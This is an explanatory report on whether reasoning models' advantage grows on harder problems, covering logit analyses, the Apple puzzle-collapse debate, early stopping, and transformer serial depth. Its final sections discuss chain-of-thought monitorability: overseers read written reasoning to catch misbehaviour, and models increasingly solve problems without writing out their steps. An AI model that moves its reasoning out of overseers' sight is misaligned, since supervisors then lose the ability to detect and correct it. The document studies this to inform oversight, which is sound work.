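However, the Rasch model's predictions are off for some task lengths. Progress was 14 points a year slower than predicted on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and 8 points a year faster on tasks of over 4 hours, with the error changing steadily between those bands. Meng and colleagues discuss only the faster progress on the longest tasks. The slower progress on short tasks could mean that progress favoured long tasks somewhat more than they acknowledge, or that some short tasks are hard for models for reasons that human completion time doesn't capture.

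METR's data can't show how much of any excess comes from the models, because newer models nearly always ran in newer harnesses. A harness is the program that gives an agent's model tools and feeds the results back to it, and the choice of harness can change scores as much as the choice of model. When Meng and colleagues restricted the longest tasks to a single harness with models from both periods, only one newer model remained, and it wasn't a reasoning model. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, has the same problem. The excess on its hardest tasks was 2.3 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero.

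### An extra gain on hard programming problems

To avoid the problem of harnesses, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, which is separate from LiveCodeBench Pro and has a model read a contest problem and write the program directly. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems. Fourteen models came out before the cutoff and 52 after it, including 32 reasoning models. People labeled the problems easy, medium or hard, and the models' overall success rates were 83%, 45% and 18%, respectively.

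The analysis estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then holds it fixed. If the estimate also used the hard problems, an extra gain on them would raise the newer models' estimated ability, and the analysis would miss most of it. In a simulation with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits, an analysis that used the hard problems to estimate ability recovered only 0.016 logits.

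The next step looks only at the 350 hard problems and fits

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \alpha\,\hat{\theta}_m + c_i + \delta \cdot \text{post}_m$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_m$ is model $m$'s ability from the first step, and $c_i$ is how easy hard problem $i$ is. $\text{post}_m$ is 1 for models released after the cutoff and 0 for the others, so δ is the gain, in logits, that newer models make on hard problems beyond what their results on easier problems predict.

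The remaining number, α, is the discrimination of the hard problems relative to the rest. If α is above 1, more capable models pull further ahead on hard problems even without any special gain. Most of the more capable models are also the newer ones, so α and δ are hard to estimate separately from the data. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate both together, even the sign of δ depended on the calculation's starting point. They therefore fixed α at three values and reported δ for each.

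The extra gain on hard problems, δ, depends on α, which is how discriminating hard problems are relative to the others. δ was +0.40 logits with α = 1, +0.74 with α = 0.83 (their estimate from the data), and +1.35 with α = 0.55. They chose the smallest of these as their main result. The extra gain would vanish if hard problems were about a fifth more discriminating than the others (α ≈ 1.22), but they found no evidence that α is above 1.

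The +0.40 is already corrected for errors in the ability estimates, which carry over into the second step. Meng and colleagues ran the same procedure on artificial results with no extra gain and got +0.08 because of these errors. Correcting for them lowered the raw result from +0.45 to +0.40.

A gain of 0.40 logits multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 and raises a solve rate of 18% to 25%. On a single attempt, the older models solved 3.8% of the hard problems and the newer ones solved 27.6%, a gap of about 2.3 logits. Very roughly, the 0.40-logit gain is less than a fifth of that gap, and the newer models' results on easier problems predict the rest.

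The extra gain doesn't seem to depend on the logistic curve. Meng and colleagues also matched older and newer models with similar scores on the easier problems, and the newer ones had 1.84 times the odds of solving a hard problem. That comparison covers only weaker models, because no older model scores as high on the easier problems as the best newer ones.

More attempts alone don't explain the gain on hard problems either. With ten attempts per problem, the older models solved only 7.0% of the hard problems. If the attempts had been independent, they would have solved 19.6%, but these models tended to fail the same problems every time.

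### How far the result reaches

To see how much the estimate might vary, Meng and colleagues resampled their data 1,500 times. Resampling problems gave a 95% interval of +0.16 to +0.67, and resampling models gave +0.09 to +0.60. When they resampled whole families of models, grouped by developer, the uncorrected interval was −0.25 to +0.73. With only eleven families, that interval is bound to be wide, but it includes zero, so the result may not hold for a new developer's models.

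Much of the uncertainty comes from OpenAI's models. Without them, the uncorrected estimate falls from +0.45 to +0.15, while dropping any other developer leaves it between +0.44 and +0.55. Comparing older and newer models only within the same family gives a corrected estimate of +0.52, based on the four developers with models on both sides of the cutoff. Without OpenAI, this estimate falls to +0.19, with an interval that includes zero. The extra gain is therefore fairly well supported for OpenAI's models but doubtful for other developers' models.

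The result also depends on which easier problems are used to estimate a model's ability. The uncorrected estimate is +0.72 with only the easy problems and +0.32 with only the medium ones. Meng and colleagues expected some variation, but a ceiling effect could also produce it. Recent models solve nearly all the easy problems, so a few faulty tests among them would make the best models look less able than they are, and their results on hard problems would then look better than expected. Models score further below the maximum on medium problems, so +0.32 may be the safer estimate.

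The result is also weak evidence about whether reasoning training is the cause, because models released after September 2024 differ from earlier ones in size, training data and much else. When Meng and colleagues separated the newer models by training, the standard ones had an extra gain of about 0.33 logits, and the reasoning models gained about 0.29 logits more than that. They call this split exploratory because the reasoning models' additional gain was slightly negative in an earlier version of the data with fewer models. Reasoning training may also have contributed to the standard models' extra gain, since some of them, like DeepSeek-V3, were trained on the output of reasoning models.

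All of this evidence comes from programming contests. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis on mathematics contests from 2025, but each contest had results for at most two models from before the cutoff, so they could not make the comparison.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues partly addresses both gaps, because it concerns mathematics and holds the starting model constant. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same supply of problems, some with solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, and others with their own solutions. Training on the larger model's solutions raised accuracy on the 60 AIME problems by 13 to 16 percentage points, while training on their own solutions changed it by between −1.5 and +3.3.

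The researchers then tested whether distillation helped especially with the 22 problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. They used a logistic regression that accounted for distillation's larger overall gain, with a copy of the model trained on its own correct solutions as the baseline. Distillation added about 1.9 logits on these problems (interval 1.25 to 2.56). Training on the model's own majority answers added 0.2, which was indistinguishable from zero.

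This effect is much larger than the one in LiveCodeBench, but it was measured on 22 problems with one small model. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference between distillation and self-training was not significant.

### Scores near zero

Logits correct for the ceiling and the floor, but they also magnify small differences near both. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. That 5.3-point difference is 1.1 logits, the same logit gain as a rise from 50% to 76%.

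Those are not equal achievements. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 24% of its questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options each. Blind guessing on those questions alone could earn nearly 5% of the marks, more than GPT-4o's whole score.

A score of exactly zero, like every model's score on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, has no logit, and it can hide a lot of progress. A model whose solve rate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would gain about 7 logits but would still almost certainly score zero.

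The way Phan and colleagues chose their questions creates another difficulty. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human experts to review. Models still scored above zero on the finished test, which Phan and colleagues attribute to noise, since a model can miss a question once and guess it correctly the next time. They warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

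### Luck and weak spots in the hard tier

A hard tier appears to improve when a researcher sorts problems by a model's own results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on a test, and one attempt at each decides its tier. The problems it fails form a "hard" tier with a score of 0%, and those it solves form an "easy" tier with a score of 100%. On a second attempt, the same model will solve about half the problems in each tier. The hard tier appears to gain about 50 points and the easy tier to lose about 50, although the model hasn't changed.

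Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is weaker when problems really do differ in difficulty. If half the problems have a true solve rate of 80% and the other half 20%, the tier of failures rises from 0% to 32% on the second attempt, and the tier of successes falls from 100% to 68%. More attempts help as well. If true solve rates range evenly from 0% to 100%, the problems that a model fails in all *n* attempts have an average true solve rate of

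$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

which is 33% after one attempt, 17% after four and 8% after ten.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect by testing Qwen3-8B twice, with no training in between, on 1,163 MATH problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. With one attempt per problem in each test, the model seemed to learn 100 problems and lose 120. These attempts used a setting that should make output repeatable, but the way a server groups requests can still change an answer. With 128 attempts per problem and a rule that ignored small changes, repeated comparisons showed at most 7 problems learned and 9 lost.

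Making many attempts at each problem does not remove the effect entirely. On the AIME, the untrained model failed 25 problems in all 128 attempts at each, then solved 7 of them when given another 128. It solved each of the seven only once, so a researcher who counted any success as a new ability would have credited it with seven new abilities.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared successive versions of small models and found gains on hard questions and losses on easy ones. Each model made ten attempts at each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen3, with thinking off, scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5. Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the difference was too large to be explained by variation between attempts, and set aside questions that both versions always got right or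 both always got wrong, which made up 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen.

Scores rose on 163 of the 454 remaining questions where Llama 3 had scored 20% or less, and fell on none of them. They fell on 105 of the 187 where it had scored 80% or more, and rose on none. The pattern was even stronger for Qwen. A chart of these results by tier would seem to show that the model had become much better at hard questions, even though the overall gain was under 2 points and neither version of Llama was a reasoning model.

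Part of this one-sidedness is arithmetic. The smallest change that counted for Llama was about 17 percentage points, so a question that started at 10% couldn't fall far enough to count as worse, and one that started at 90% couldn't rise far enough to count as better.

Luck between attempts can't explain the rest, because many of the changes were very large, with a median of 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen among the questions that changed. Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while Qwen3 got worse at law, and regression to the mean alone would not produce declines in different subjects for different models. The evidence is weakest for Qwen3's 254 declines, because randomly shuffling the two versions' labels could produce as many.

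A likely explanation is that each model has its own weak spots. A hard tier built from one model's failures contains many problems that are hard for that model in particular, so another model of equal ability will usually do better there. Grading difficulty with a separate batch of attempts from the same model removes the effect of luck but leaves the effect of its weak spots, so human labels or an unrelated third model are safer.

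The AIME, MATH, METR and LiveCodeBench comparisons all rely on human judgements of difficulty, so neither luck nor a model's particular weak spots can explain their patterns. Weak spots could explain the distillation result, because its 22 hard problems are the ones that Qwen3-8B found hard. After 1,408 attempts, luck plays little part in the choice of those problems, but a teacher with different strengths could have raised Qwen3-8B's results most on them without being especially good at hard problems in general.

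## Does the advantage last on the hardest problems?

Researchers can make some puzzles harder by enlarging them, so they don't need a model's results to decide which cases are hard. This avoids the selection effects that distort hard tiers. In June 2025, a team at Apple used four such puzzles to test whether reasoning models keep their lead as problems grow. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that the lead disappears past a certain size, where reasoning models and standard models both scored zero. The national press covered the paper, and it quickly drew rebuttals, most of them about how to interpret the zero scores.

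### Four puzzles that grow

The team compared two matched pairs: DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator replayed the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The first puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty space and have to swap sides. They can only move forward, by sliding or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The goal in Blocks World is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

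| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size *n* | Where reasoning models collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n-1$ | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2-1$ | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to *n* | by 30 blocks (DeepSeek-R1) |

In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs, but failed with nine. In Blocks World, R1's success rate had already fallen to 44.1% with four blocks.

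Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds of model failed, though the reasoning models didn't collapse until the puzzles were larger.

A uniform gain in logits would produce much of this shape. Also, 25 failures don't establish that a solve rate is zero, since a model with a true solve rate of 5% would fail 25 times in a row about 28% of the time.

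The team also found that the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but only up to about the size at which the models began to fail. Beyond that size, their chains of thought got shorter, although most were far below the token limit. This finding is harder to attribute to scoring. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

The content of Claude's thinking also changed with puzzle size. On medium-sized puzzles it usually went through wrong solutions first and reached a correct one late. On the largest puzzles it often settled on an early wrong solution and never reached a correct one.

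### Contest mathematics at equal compute

The team turned to puzzles because its results in mathematics were ambiguous. It had given both models in each pair the same total number of tokens per problem and compared their pass@k. Standard models write shorter answers, so they get more attempts from the same number of tokens.

The reasoning and standard models performed about equally on MATH-500. o1's 34.5-point gain on MATH is consistent with this because it comes from comparing single attempts. A gap appeared on the 2024 AIME and was wider on the 2025 AIME.

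One explanation is that the AIME is harder than MATH-500 and reasoning helps more on harder problems. The other is that the older tests had leaked into the training data. A standard model that has seen a problem and its solution in training may recall the answer without working it out, which leaves little for thinking to add. The MATH problems had been public for years and the 2025 AIME was new, so both explanations predict the same order of gains across the tests.

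People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests the 2025 contest was slightly easier, but the models did worse on it. This points to leakage as the reason the gap widened between those two years. The evidence is weak because humans and models often find different problems hard and each year has only 30 problems. These results can't separate leakage from difficulty for the step from MATH-500 to the 2024 AIME.

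### Long answers and early stops

The most common objection to the puzzle results was that the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles require very long answers. Lawsen (2025) estimated about ten tokens per move in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. At that rate, listing the moves for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens. Listing them for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit even without any thinking.

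Lawsen acknowledges that this can't explain a collapse at eight or nine discs, and argues instead that the models chose to cut their answers short. In one rerun cited in the comment, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, where they removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early: around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. The token limit can't explain errors this early, but the models may still have handled the task differently because it looked long.

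Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues later tested this directly in *Lost in Context* (2026). They gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, all of which fit within the models' token limits. A panel of other language models then read the reasoning and sorted the failures into those where the model abandoned the task as too long and those where it tried but got the answer wrong.

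The two models from Apple's matched pairs stopped early most often. Abandoned tasks made up 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, and both models refused nearly all of the largest puzzles. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Early stopping would also explain why chains of thought got shorter on the largest puzzles.

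These percentages don't show how many of the abandoned puzzles the models could have solved. However, Igbinedion and colleagues cut the rate of this behaviour by more than half with a small amount of fine-tuning on successful reasoning that contained no remarks about running out of room. This also raised accuracy more than fine-tuning on all the correct solutions did. At least part of the collapse therefore came from behaviour that training could change.

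One of Apple's results fits this explanation. Claude with thinking got through more than 100 moves correctly with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins by moving the top 11 to the middle peg, and that begins by moving the top 10 to the last peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the 10-disc solution. If Claude was following the shortest solution both times, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. The number of moves already made can't explain that, but Claude taking a different approach to a task that looks too long could.

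Early stopping is only part of the explanation, though. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight discs upwards. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs upwards and often moved back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

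Short requests remove the problem of length but may add another, because a model that starts from a half-moved tower has to work out which way the sequence was going. If it writes all the moves in one long list, it can continue the pattern of its earlier moves.

### River crossings with no solution

The original River Crossing test mistakenly included puzzles that have no solution. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, which is too few to get six or more pairs across. Lawsen pointed out that the models had scored zero for failing to solve these impossible puzzles.

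Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. That argument is correct, though limited, and the length of the answer also can't explain a failure on an 11-move puzzle.

But it depended on the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, ten times each. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 trips. It struggled when four pairs, and especially five, had to cross in a three-person boat.

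This is because a boat for four can take two complete pairs across and bring one pair back, over and over, without ever separating an actor from their agent. With 100 pairs this takes 197 trips, but the solver only has to repeat the same two steps. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check every trip, and with five pairs very few sequences work.

Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across these puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule gives each one, whereas Blocks World needs far fewer moves but has many options at each step. The Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, even though the simulator accepted any valid solution.

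Shojaee and colleagues partly agree. Their models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that need about ten. They suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. They use size only to compare results within one type of puzzle. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the results less general, because the number of discs or pairs at which a model collapses is then little help in predicting where it will fail on other tasks.

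### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen tested whether the models understood the Tower of Hanoi by asking several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, a list of 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues compared this to letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. Programs that solve these puzzles are standard exercises and were probably in the training data. The team wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

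"The Illusion of Thinking" had already tested models with the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, and their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Together with Lawsen's test, this suggests that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out over hundreds of moves, so neither missing knowledge nor poor search seems to be the main problem on this puzzle.

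The team found the same with Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence. The algorithm in that prompt is a backtracking search, which tries moves one at a time and returns to an earlier position when it gets stuck. A model that follows it exactly may have to write out far more than the 24 moves of the solution, so it still has most of the work to do.

Researchers still disagree about why the models fail to carry out a known method. One suggestion was that language models pick each token partly at random, so a long list is bound to contain an error. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making R1 always choose its most likely next token. R1 did slightly worse, failing at eight discs instead of nine in Tower of Hanoi and at only four blocks in Blocks World.

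That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to such errors accumulating. In its tests, models had to give only the first part of a ten-disc solution, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as the required number of moves grew, following the curve that small, accumulating errors would produce.

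### Harder versions of eight tasks

A study published before Apple's also found that the benefit fades. In March 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared four standard models with five reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including contest mathematics, graduate-level science and planning a meeting around many constraints. Two others were classic computer science problems: 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, and the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points.

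| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| 3SAT | 13.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| Travelling salesman | 10.2 | 45.8 | 56.4 |
| Meeting planning | 27.9 | 86.1 | 62.0 |

Reasoning models did better on every kind of task, but within a task their advantage shrank as the problems became more complex, for example when there were more points to visit or fewer free slots for a meeting. This agrees with Apple's pattern on the harder problems, and it comes from a wider range of tasks, most of which don't need answers hundreds of lines long.

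Balachandran and colleagues also measured how much extra attempts could raise a standard model's score if a perfect checker picked the right answer. On the science questions, five attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to the 77.7% that the best reasoning model averaged with one attempt. On 3SAT, five attempts raised it only from 13.0% to 35.1%. With up to 50 times as many attempts, standard models approached the reasoning models on some tasks, but the extra attempts helped less on the most complex problems.

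Reasoning models also gained from extra attempts with a perfect checker, so a low score on one attempt didn't always mean that a model couldn't solve a problem.

### Where the limit stands in late 2026

Newer models still fail when puzzles get large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

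A sudden drop in accuracy shows that the models have a limit, but not what kind. Utsho and colleagues take it as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts rather than real step-by-step reasoning. But they define the point of collapse as the problem size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. Under their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, a small, constant chance of error at each move also produces a sharp drop, with no change in how the model reasons.

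A model's limit on the Tower of Hanoi can also look more fixed than it is. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a model that can make 16 times as many correct moves as its predecessor can handle only four more discs.

On tests with problems of fixed size, many scores that were once near zero have risen a long way. Every model in the US institute's 2024 tests failed Cybench's longest hacking tasks, but a newer model has since solved them all. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters and had expected 32% by the end of the year.

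Programming shows a similar change, though on easier problems. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, had 13 models solve 99 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, in seven languages and with one attempt each. These are some of the results from November 2026:

| Accepted solutions (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99 | 94 | 73 |
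| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 94 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Eleven of the 13 models scored at least 90% in every tier. Only the two weakest still lost much accuracy on the hard problems. Rua and colleagues warn that the problems and many good solutions are public and almost certainly in the training data, so a model may be recalling a solution instead of working one out.

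The length of the answers is consistent with that warning. GPT-6 Astra used an average of only 321 tokens per solution, including any reasoning, while GLM-5.3 Flash used about 6,500 and solved slightly fewer problems. Whether GPT-6 Astra had memorized the solutions or the problems were easy for it, it hardly needed a long chain of thought. As a model gets better at answering problems directly, long reasoning can stop helping on them.

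LeetCode's hard problems are also far easier than LiveCodeBench Pro's, on which every model tested scored zero in June 2025. That result is as old as Apple's paper, so it can't show where the limit is now.

The collapse that Apple found therefore marked a limit that has since moved. The limit already varied by model in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro solved river crossings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had failed. Some of the collapse also came from models' tendency to stop early. At any given time, some problems are still too hard for both reasoning models and standard models, and the advantage disappears on those. It is less clear how much reasoning helped move the limit, because the recent FrontierMath and LeetCode scores don't include a comparison with a standard model built on the same base.

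## Why does step-by-step reasoning help most on problems with many steps?

Reasoning helps most on problems with many steps, each of which the model can usually do on its own. This could be because language models can do only a limited amount of work in sequence before they have to write something down, and because they make small mistakes that build up over a long solution. The first limitation explains why models need to write out steps at all. But standard models write out their steps too, so accumulating mistakes better explain the gap between them and reasoning models.

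### A fixed amount of sequential work per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top layer's output determines the next token. The model then adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. If a problem needs more dependent steps than fit into one pass through the stack, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

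The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but someone with enough helpers could add them in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. A transformer can likewise do many operations in parallel. The solution to the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi is also long, at 1,023 moves, but each move can be worked out without the earlier ones. If the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the size rank of the disc that moves, with the smallest disc as 1.

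Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, measure the number of rounds by circuit depth. They break a computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, and the depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second also has to add four numbers, which takes two more rounds, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3, so the whole network has a depth of 9.

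The theoretical results that Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise treat a transformer as a shallow circuit. For an input of length *n*, the circuit's depth is constant or proportional to log *n*, depending on the assumptions. If some widely believed conjectures hold, an ordinary computer working in sequence can efficiently solve some problems that no circuit this shallow can solve. One such problem is planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. A transformer that has to answer such a problem without intermediate steps will fail on large enough cases, however well it is trained. Chain of thought removes this limit because the model runs through its layers again for each token it writes.

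These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. They don't give the input size at which a particular model starts to fail, and nobody has shown that a typical contest problem needs more depth than a large model has.

### How deep current models are

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything readable, such as a written token. They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so it rises only 2.6-fold while the parameter count rises 27-fold. By this measure, the small model can match the serial depth of one pass of the large one by writing three tokens.

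That comparison makes the small model look more capable than it is, since a single token carries very little information from one pass to the next. The depth figures also overstate how many steps of reasoning fit into a pass, because most of the depth comes from the long sums inside each layer. The number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a little over a hundred, is a better guide to the number of useful steps.

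Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal width *d* and a text of *S* tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width raises the depth by less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

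Developers have mostly made models larger without adding many layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Instead of adding many layers, developers have added sequential computation by training models to write more.

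Other designs could do more sequential computation without writing out each step. A looped transformer sends its output through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal activations back into itself instead of writing out its steps, so its depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of unwritten steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes, is a borderline case. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model is 28.6 times as deep as the comparable Gemma 4 model if the information passed between revisions is unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if it is readable.

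OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may also be deeper than its predecessors. According to some press reports, it is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra could have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

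### Harder problems without written working

Depth limits what a model can do without writing out its steps, and models can get better at using the depth they have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this because supervisors read a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they can't read steps that the model never writes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

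In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The earlier models had managed problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and the time a problem takes people is a rough guide to how many dependent steps it contains.

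A jump of this size is hard to explain by depth alone if Astra is at most two or three times as deep as the models before it. Training can also fit more reasoning into each pass. Sheffield and colleagues describe a way to train a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in a single pass, without adding depth. A model may also have learned a way to reach the answer in fewer steps.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a base model is about the next token of real text, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gathers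 evidence for the same link and argues that lowering perplexity reliably makes models better at reasoning without writing out their steps.

The link with perplexity seems real, but it isn't evidence for a particular mechanism. Developers usually lower perplexity by using more parameters, more data and sometimes more layers, and any of these could help a model answer directly.

The range of problems on which written reasoning helps therefore keeps shifting. If a model can solve a six-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, a chain of thought adds little there, and the gains should appear on longer problems. This may be partly why GPT-6 Astra needed so few tokens on LeetCode's hard tier.

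The measured benefit of writing out steps is clearest when the comparison is with no written working at all, as with the standard Qwen3-VL-32B on the Korean entrance exam. Limited depth probably accounts for some of that gain. It explains much less of o1's advantage over GPT-4o on the AIME, because GPT-4o also wrote out its solutions. An AIME solution may take a few dozen dependent steps, which can be written in a few hundred tokens. A reasoning model writes thousands, so most of the extra text must serve some other purpose.

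### Small errors over many steps

A long solution gives a model many chances to go wrong. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is, then the whole solution succeeds with probability

$$P = s^n$$

The table compares a model that gets 95% of its steps right with one that gets 99% right. The last column uses the logit scale, on which the better solver's advantage would be the same at every difficulty under the Rasch model.

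| Steps | *s* = 0.95 | *s* = 0.99 | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 50 | 3.2 |
| 300 | about 0% | 5% | 5 | 12.4 |

The gap between the two models peaks at 54 percentage points, at about 40 steps, and then shrinks as the better model begins to fail too. A small, steady improvement per step is therefore enough to produce Apple's three regimes, even if the model reasons the same way at every problem size. Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% also increases the number of steps a model can complete half the time from 13 or 14 to 69.

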